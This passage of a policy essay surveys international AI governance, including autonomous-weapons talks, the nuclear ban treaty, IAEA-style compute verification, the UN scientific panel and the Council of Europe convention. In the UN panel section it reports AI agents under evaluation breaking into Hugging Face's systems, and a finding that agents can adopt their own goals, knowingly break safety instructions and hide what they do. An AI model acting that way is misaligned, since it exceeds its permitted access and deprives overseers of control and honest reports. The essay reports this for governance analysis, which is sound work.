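Russia made procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. Those laws do already apply, and an army that fires a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians breaks them, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. But they set no minimum time for an officer to review a strike, and no standard for how predictable a weapon must be before an army may use it. Most governments at the conference thought that states had not designed these laws for automated targeting.

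China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed banning only weapons with a list of extreme features, including being impossible to switch off once started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could accept this ban while giving up very little.

The Holy See has also appealed to the Martens clause, which since 1899 has invoked the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience to protect people in cases that no treaty covers. In a 2024 statement it cited a "growing 'conscience publique'" about military AI. The legal scholar Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examines the Holy See's case for a ban in light of this clause. The clause is a good reason to negotiate a new treaty but probably not a substitute for one, since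 in 1996 the International Court of Justice accepted that it applies to nuclear weapons and still did not find them illegal in all circumstances.

The conference did agree that the experts should draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. JURIST reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the agreement a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

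Both have a point. The experts' previous task was to list the elements of an instrument, and drafting one goes further. But the United States and Russia conceded nothing, because either can still refuse a binding text in 2028. Even if they accept one, a protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states agree to be bound by it. Guterres's deadline has passed, and binding rules are unlikely before 2029.

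### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of a treaty could move talks from a forum where every party has a veto to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia voting against. A majority of its members had already used this route to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to open negotiations on what became the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Negotiators first met in March 2017 and adopted the text that July by 122 votes to 1. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Holy See took part in the negotiations, and the conference's rules allowed it to vote. It signed and ratified the treaty on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature, becoming one of the first parties.

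Papal teaching was moving in the same direction. In 1982 John Paul II judged that nuclear deterrence could be morally acceptable as a step toward disarmament. In 2017 Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use.

The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and had 74 parties by late 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined, nor has any NATO member. The talks went quickly mainly because the states with the most to lose stayed away. In paragraph 194, Leo acknowledges that their absence may leave the treaty "largely symbolic".

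The treaty's supporters reply that a ban makes a weapon shameful, so even states outside it have to justify themselves and banks become reluctant to finance the manufacturers. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", language close to what the treaty's members had adopted in June. But the war in Ukraine explains that wording at least as well, and the nuclear powers have kept modernising their arsenals, so Leo's description seems about right so far.

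The Vatican has since connected nuclear arms with AI. InfoVaticana's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it promoted a Rome declaration on limiting military AI and advancing nuclear disarmament. That October, one of its diplomats called the renewed prominence of nuclear weapons in military doctrine "particularly troubling", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*.

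### Prospects for an AI treaty

The nuclear precedent suggests that willing states could write a strong AI treaty within a year or two, and that the leading powers would ignore it. How much this would matter depends on what the treaty covers.

A ban on autonomous weapons could do some good even if the United States and Russia did not join. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but dozens could build or buy a drone that selects its own targets. If most of the 98 states on the campaign's list joined, the ban would restrain many armies that might otherwise acquire such drones, although it would not protect them from an enemy that had not joined. Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning landmines because they could not accept that risk.

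A treaty on frontier models would suffer more than the nuclear ban if the United States or China stayed out, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. But its members could use access to their markets as leverage. The nuclear ban's members cannot, because nuclear states do not depend on selling them warheads. Market leverage would not work for models that armies use in secret.

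Rival powers are most likely to accept a narrow rule that requires each of them to give up little. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the ban on blinding lasers, weapons that none of them needed to win a war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, but neither had much reason to cheat, since a government gains little from software that could start a nuclear war without its consent.

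Limits on the race itself would require the United States and China to give up much more. The 1972 missile freeze between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that enemies can accept such limits. But each side already had enough missiles to destroy the other, so a few more would have made little difference, whereas the United States and China do not yet think they have enough AI.

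## An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

Rival powers are unlikely to limit their best AI models unless each can check on the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this kind of checking for nuclear material. Its inspectors visit plants to make sure governments are not diverting it to weapons.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Statute

The first attempt at international nuclear control was far more ambitious than the IAEA, and it failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work in the world, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would license and inspect all other nuclear work. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the few it had. Baruch also insisted that no country should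 be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

The Soviet Union replied five days later that states should first ban and destroy nuclear weapons, then work out inspections. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up those bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant it could not go ahead. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

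An AI treaty would face the same problem of sequence. The leading country would want inspections before it stopped, and the trailing country would suspect that the inspections were meant to keep it behind.

President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in 1953, under which states would keep their own plants and an agency would help them use nuclear technology peacefully in return for checks. The agency's Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), dates from 23 October 1956 and entered into force on 29 July 1957. Under Article II, the IAEA must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose.

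The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, extended the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament.

The IAEA gives its poorer members practical help. Addressing its 178 members for the Holy See, Archbishop Gallagher praised its programmes for cancer treatment, food production and plastic pollution as well as its inspections (Gallagher (2024), in *Statement of the Holy See to the 68th General Conference*). Such programmes give officials who are not concerned with nuclear weapons, such as health ministers, a reason to want their country to stay in good standing.

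### How the IAEA checks a country

The checks, which the IAEA calls safeguards, follow a regular order:

1. The government signs a safeguards agreement that gives inspectors a legal right to enter its nuclear sites.
2. It declares what each site is for and lists the nuclear material there by type, quantity, form and exact location.
3. The IAEA adds up the accounts to see whether any material is missing.
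4. Inspectors visit to count and measure the material, and they leave seals and cameras behind.
5. Analysts compare the declarations with the inspectors' findings and with outside information, and reach a conclusion about the country roughly once a year.
6. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds a breach, it reports the country to the UN Security Council.

The accounting in the third step is simple in principle. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104 kg, 1 kg is missing.

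The IAEA judges whether a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A missing kilogram is well below either threshold and may just be residue in the pipes. But a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors need the seals and cameras too.

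The agency also has to work quickly. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a well-prepared government could turn the plutonium into a weapon within weeks.

Checking a country's accounts of its nuclear material does not reveal material it never declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared sites and found nothing wrong. In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed on the Additional Protocol, under which a country provides more information and admits inspectors to undeclared places at short notice. The protocol is optional, and in April 2026 the Holy See (2026) called for every country to adopt it.

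The last step is the weakest. The Board's 35 member states decide by vote, with no veto, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can block them. Baruch's problem with the veto therefore remains. In 1993 the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council because the country's declaration did not match the inspectors' samples. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

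Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) nevertheless judges the safeguards "extraordinarily successful", apart from the failure in Iraq. It credits the agency with helping to reverse the other breaches it discovered, except in North Korea, and counted Iran as a success "thus far". Later events have weakened the judgment on Iran. According to *US-Iran deal* (Johnson, 2026), the United States and Iran signed an initial memorandum in June 2026 aimed at ending a war, but verification of Iran's nuclear programme was still a key sticking point. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, offered to meet both sides. Governments that have been at war may still need an inspector they both trust to verify nuclear material, but the agency could not prevent the war.

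### Proposals for AI since 2023

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee only projects above a certain level of ability or computing power. It could inspect systems, restrict their release and require audits.

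That June, UN Secretary-General Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. A month later he also mentioned the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. Neither of those bodies inspects companies, so his support was less specific than OpenAI's proposal.

The advisory body that Guterres appointed considered an agency and decided in September 2024 not to recommend one yet. It preferred lighter arrangements, such as a scientific panel and regular talks between governments, but thought states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

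Altman repeated his call at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (Kalak, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*, 2026). Supporting the idea has placed few demands on OpenAI so far, because no such body exists. In September, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI to be regulated in the same way as nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). On 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree by next year on a framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

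The most detailed treaty design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting development, possibly for decades, whereas OpenAI wanted to supervise it. People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" may therefore want either a halt to development or supervision of it.

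The proposed agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Companies could keep running existing models. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored building. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could also verify compliance for itself.

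These limits are strict enough to prohibit training models like DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which their developers have already released for free. Scher and colleagues estimate that training these models took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign the agreement, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

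Other researchers ask which of the IAEA's methods would work for AI, whatever the treaty's terms. A Lawfare article recommends the agency's verification methods as a model because nations will want to be confident of catching any country that cheats. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools. Krawec rates a public database of news, patents, research papers and chip shipments as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA has an internal version, which collects new material twice a day for analysts to check. Voluntary reports by companies get a middling score. A compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre scores low because nobody currently has the power to demand one.

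### What inspectors could count

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips. This assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The run then needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which is 2.5 million seconds when spread across all the chips.

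A project of this size is hard to hide. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the chips alone would cost some $3 billion. With cooling, they might draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Very few companies can make such chips, so inspectors could compare factory records with deliveries.

The developer could also finish the same run with fewer chips over a longer time, using about 8,000 chips for a year. The best equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity is therefore an amount of chip time, not a number of chips. The table shows how long different groups of chips would need to reach the two limits in the draft agreement and to complete the run in the example.

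| Chips | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 10^24 FLOP (ban above this) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 8,000 | 52 minutes | 3.6 days | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These figures support the limit of 16 chips, because a group that stayed within it would need five years to reach the banned level. The group could still pass the lower limit in under three weeks with no inspector present. A large data centre could exceed the banned level in less than a day, so yearly visits would be far too infrequent. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous access at first.

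Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid, but counting them does not show what they are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the numbers in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would pick some chips and check that their snapshots matched the record.

Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The snapshots have to be genuine, however, and the company might be able to falsify them because it owns the chips. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent methods of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers,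 so that one method could detect a violation that another missed. They also found that most of the necessary technology still had to be built or properly tested.

### What the count misses

Training methods keep getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^22 after three years, and the group with 16 chips could train it in 67 days instead of five years. Some reductions are sudden, such as the roughly sevenfold cut that came with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

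An agency could lower its limits every year, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible, and propose banning research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is probably the hardest part of their plan to accept, because inspectors would have to look for useful ideas that may fit on a page, whereas nuclear inspectors look for metal.

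Copied weights are another gap, because someone who steals or downloads a model doesn't need a training run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The count also covers only training. A model can often answer harder questions if it gets more computing time for each one, and a company can run thousands of copies on the chips that trained it. Scher and colleagues accept that their framework depends on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once one exists, inspectors would also have to control use, which means looking much more closely at what customers do. Developers already have unreleased models, so an agency that monitored only training might well start work too late.

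### Whether AI is enough like nuclear technology

The most common objection to the comparison is that software, unlike plutonium, is not scarce. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Supporters reply that inspectors would control chips instead of software, and that the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies.

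This is a good answer for new training runs, but less so for finished models. Even chips can be smuggled, and Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That would be more than enough for the training run in the example.

The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors, such as those in Japan. The government signs the agreement and then makes the companies comply. This weakens another objection, that private firms build AI whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because an inspector with access to a company's servers might copy a model worth billions, whereas an inspector who learns how much plutonium is in a store cannot take it away. Scher and colleagues list such leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

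Critics pay less attention to who submits to inspection. The IAEA mostly checks countries that have promised not to build a bomb. The five nuclear powers in the NPT accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer, and the agency does not count their warheads. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China. Its inspectors would be more like the American and Soviet officers who counted each other's missiles than the IAEA's inspectors in Japan.

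*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two researchers at the same institute, notes that countries used separate treaties to create the IAEA, stop the spread of nuclear weapons and, with START in 1991, limit the two largest arsenals. An AI treaty modelled on the IAEA alone would lack limits like those in START, which matter most for the AI race.

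People also disagree about whether the danger from AI is real. Chatham House argues that nuclear weapons posed a known and measurable risk from early on, because everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that fear of nuclear war was a key reason for creating the IAEA. No AI system has caused comparable destruction. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

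Scher and colleagues answer that governments do not need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks in the nuclear industry. The argument is reasonable, but it works only on governments that accept a risk of around 10 per cent, and many politicians think the figure is close to zero.

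The history of nuclear oversight supports the sceptics less than they suppose. In 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but the Baruch Plan still failed. By 1957 governments had a working agency, the IAEA, largely because the new plan asked less of them and offered something in return. Agreement on the danger helps, but the terms offered to governments seem to matter at least as much.

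### CERN, the climate panel and civil aviation

Some people would rather pool AI research than inspect it. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members contribute according to their national income, and its scientists publish their findings. A similar laboratory for AI would give smaller countries a share in the technology. However, CERN's yearly budget would buy only about half the chips in the example above. A laboratory that published everything would also publish the information in its models about making viruses.

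A joint laboratory would not slow the race either, unless it replaced its rivals. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed one with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, while other countries enforced a ban. This plan would still need inspectors to verify the ban.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is easier to copy. The UN has already appointed a scientific panel for AI, which the Holy See (2026) welcomed in June, citing Leo's observation that new technologies are "not yet fully predictable". States accept such panels easily because they lose no freedom by doing so. But the climate panel's main reports take several years. An AI panel would also have less access to evidence, because only a company's own staff can test a model it hasn't released, whereas anyone can measure air temperature.

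Civil aviation is the most promising alternative. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency created by a 1944 treaty, sets minimum standards. National authorities certify aircraft and license airlines, and the agency audits those authorities rather than the airlines. Countries can enforce the standards by closing their airports to airlines from countries that don't meet them. The United States, for example, does not let airlines open new American routes if it judges their home regulator too weak.

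Robert Trager and colleagues adapted this system to AI in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met the standard, and members would refuse AI products from the rest. Countries would not have to admit inspectors from rival powers to their data centres. The plan fits the principle of subsidiarity, because national regulators would handle most of the oversight and the international body would step in only where they fell short.

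It also has a known weakness. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that the American regulator had left much of the safety certification to Boeing. Other countries had largely trusted the American certificate. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. AI companies matter even more to their governments than Boeing does, so foreign regulators would need the right to run their own tests.

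Something like the aviation system is probably enough for most AI products. The case for inspectors is strongest for the largest training runs, where the danger may arise before there is a product to certify.

### Leo's comparison with nuclear energy

At the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. His remark is close to Article II of the IAEA's Statute and fits what the Vatican had been saying about nuclear power. Twenty days earlier, the Holy See (2026) had called the peaceful use of nuclear power "a tangible example of how science and technology can serve humanity".

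In the same speech, Leo XIV said that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". But he did not mention the IAEA, and public control can be entirely national. France, for example, controlled its reactors before it joined the NPT in 1992. The speech supports an international agency only if we also assume that national control will fail. That assumption is plausible for the race between American and Chinese developers, but not for hospital booking software.

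The Vatican's diplomats came closer when they proposed an international organisation for AI. In *Statement by His Excellency Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher*, Gallagher (2023) described its purpose in words that closely follow Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on the right to peaceful technology. His proposal has no counterpart to Article III, which requires inspections.

Gallagher also said in the speech that UN reform should mainly mean making existing bodies work better, not multiplying institutions, which is hard to reconcile with his own proposal. His warning against turning global forums into "clubs reserved for a few elites" would seem to apply to an executive council that starts with only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues would let the council grow, but they defend a small one because it can change the rules quickly.

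Later statements have not filled the gap for civilian AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, the Holy See (2025) repeated its requests on autonomous weapons but did not ask for an agency. In Geneva on 7 July 2026, Archbishop Balestrero spoke in general terms about robust governance and accountability (de Carvalho, 2026, *Robust governance on AI is needed to ensure it serves humanity*). The supervision proposed in the November 2026 working paper concerns autonomous weapons.

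The Holy See accepts international inspections in principle. Gallagher told the IAEA in 2024 that safeguards help to build "a climate of confidence rather than mutual recrimination". Wanting the same for AI would be consistent with that view, and inspections would serve Leo's request for a slower pace better than any other proposal. Enforcement could be harder for him to accept. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but would let countries escalate to "other means at their disposal" if a project continued, a phrase that does not exclude force. Leo considers just war theory outdated, so he would find it hard to endorse an air strike on a data centre.

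### What inspectors would leave alone

Much of what worries Francis and Leo involves systems far below any limit on computing power. A firm can replace 2,000 clerks with a model that an agency approved years ago, and the warehouse software that times a worker's breaks needs very little computing power. Even thorough inspectors would have no reason to visit either workplace.

*Antiqua et Nova* warns that fabricated images and recordings damage the trust on which societies depend. Counting chips will not help with this problem either, because someone can fake a politician's voice in a few minutes with a free program on an ordinary laptop. Labelling rules, libel law and good journalism may help.

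An inspectorate could further concentrate power. Under the draft agreement, companies could keep running models they had trained before the ban, while newcomers could not legally train equally capable ones. The NPT gave the five nuclear powers a similar advantage. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply is strong if they are right about superintelligence, but it does little to address the disadvantage for a start-up in Nairobi that wants to compete with today's models.

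Leo writes, in a line quoted by Arms Control Today, that technology "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". That includes regulators, so an agency run by the two leading powers would probably put their interests first, even if its inspectors counted accurately.

The IAEA's bargain also includes access to peaceful nuclear technology, which offers a partial remedy. In Independent Catholic News' *Statement of Holy See at UN Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the Vatican's delegation asks for both stronger safeguards and wider access to this technology, especially for developing countries. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as one way to attract members, but say little about how it would work. If a country that accepted inspections received computing time and approved models for its hospitals and schools, on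 terms that no single company could change, it would have something to lose by leaving.

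## What the United Nations and treaty bodies have built

Since 2019 governments have created a scientific panel, a yearly conference, a human rights treaty, a network of testing institutes and several sets of voluntary principles. No international agency inspects AI developers, and none of these measures gives outsiders a general right to see what a company is training.

### The UN's scientific panel

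On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Secretary-General's advisory body had recommended the year before. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They publish a report each year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need, and they assess existing research instead of running their own tests. The Assembly wanted the reports to inform policy without recommending any. It also excluded military AI, so the Panel cannot advise on autonomous weapons.

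More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations recorded the United States and Paraguay as the two votes against. An American diplomat called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported.

The Assembly provided no new money for the Panel, so UN offices have to support it from existing resources. Anyone may donate as long as the gift is public. The first donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body.

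The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel (2026) cited estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. It found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act without evidence or wait for it and risk acting too late.

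One of the Panel's examples is a translation error involving Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translation software turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement that the patient had received intravenous insecticides. Developers have little commercial reason to look for such errors in a small, mostly poor market, so a world body that draws attention to them is useful.

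Most of the report summarises published studies. The British and American testing institutes probably learned little from it, but a health ministry with no AI experts can use it instead of relying on vendors' marketing material. The first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The Panel can also work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Panel published a brief on the breach on 21 September. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the Panel's conclusion that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. However, the Panel cannot demand a company's records, so after an incident it depends on what the companies and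 outside researchers disclose.

### The Global Dialogue

In the same resolution, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Every UN member can attend, as can companies, academics and campaigners. The UN says the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, from governments and more than 1,000 other organisations. Leo's message to the AI for Good summit the same week offered dialogue but no proposal.

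The session ended with a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and no negotiated agreement. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the chairs saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and gain the capacity to use it, not just access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
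- Governments must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could accept all four without changing a law or spending anything. Some participants had wanted more. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a roadmap with priorities in sequence. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

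The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could achieve more. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly may also decide during that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

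Scientific reports and talks have led to a treaty before. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, received its first report in 1990 and signed the UN climate convention in 1992. But global emissions have risen by more than half since then, so even a quick treaty may change little if its members promise only general cooperation.

### Whom the Council of Europe's convention binds

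The only binding international treaty on AI in general comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and is open to countries outside Europe.

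The convention binds only the states that ratify it, along with the EU. They must make sure that AI respects human dignity, equality and privacy, among other principles, and that someone is accountable for harm. Under Article 14, people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions. In the earlier example, a city's fraud software refused a woman housing benefit. These rights would give her much of what Leo asks for in paragraph 104.

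Her case is straightforward because a public authority used the software, and Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them in full or address their risks through "other appropriate measures".

The explanatory report that accompanies the convention accepts voluntary measures under the second option, so two countries that have ratified it might both comply while giving people different protections. Suppose a bank in each country uses the same software to refuse a loan. The first country applies the convention in full, so the customer can demand information and contest the refusal. The second encourages banks to follow a code of conduct, so the customer may have nothing to rely on except the bank's goodwill.

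This weakness resulted from a compromise. The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies, while the United States and several other non-EU governments wanted them left out unless a country chose to include them. The compromise suits states that prefer light regulation, but it badly weakens the treaty on Leo's main concern, the power of private companies.

The exceptions for security are even broader. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence, so it would not apply to a targeting system like the one in the earlier example. A government that scanned faces at its border could try to claim the national security exception.

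Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption covers most of what happens inside a frontier developer before release. The exception could matter in cases like the breach at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation when they got into another company's computers. If they had reached people's private data there, a regulator could argue that the testing had interfered with the right to privacy.

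### Signatures, ratifications and the Holy See

Albania signed the convention on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Signing shows that a country intends to join but does not oblige it to carry out the convention's terms.

The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, the day Leo signed his encyclical. It filed a formal declaration on private companies with its ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU is better placed than most to cover companies because its AI Act already applies to them.

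The convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. It had not entered into force by the end of June 2026. The EU counts toward the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council. EU countries have generally left the treaty to the Union, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's 19 other members, such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain.

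Once it does, each party will have to report within two years of joining on what it has done, and the parties will meet as a conference to discuss the reports. Each must also set up independent oversight at home, with enough power and expertise to be effective. No international inspector will check the reports, and the conference cannot fine anyone.

The Holy See took part in the negotiations as one of the Council's five observer states, with Canada, Japan, Mexico and the United States, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding*. The negotiators did much of the drafting in private, so it is hard to know how much Vatican diplomats influenced the text. They would have found the article on human dignity easy to support, but European governments had their own reasons to want it.

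The Dutch Treaty Database did not list the Holy See among the convention's signatories at the end of June 2026. This is odd, because Francis had asked for a binding treaty in December 2023, and one that his diplomats had helped to write opened for signature nine months later. Complying should require little of the Holy See, since Vatican City has had its own rules on AI since January 2025. The convention is much weaker than the treaty Francis wanted, but signing it would give the Holy See's diplomats a better answer when other governments ask what the Holy See itself has done.

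### Voluntary principles from the OECD and the G7

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI in May 2019 and updated them in 2024. By then 47 governments, counting the EU, had accepted them. The principles are not legally binding, but the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use the OECD's definition of an AI system, with small changes.

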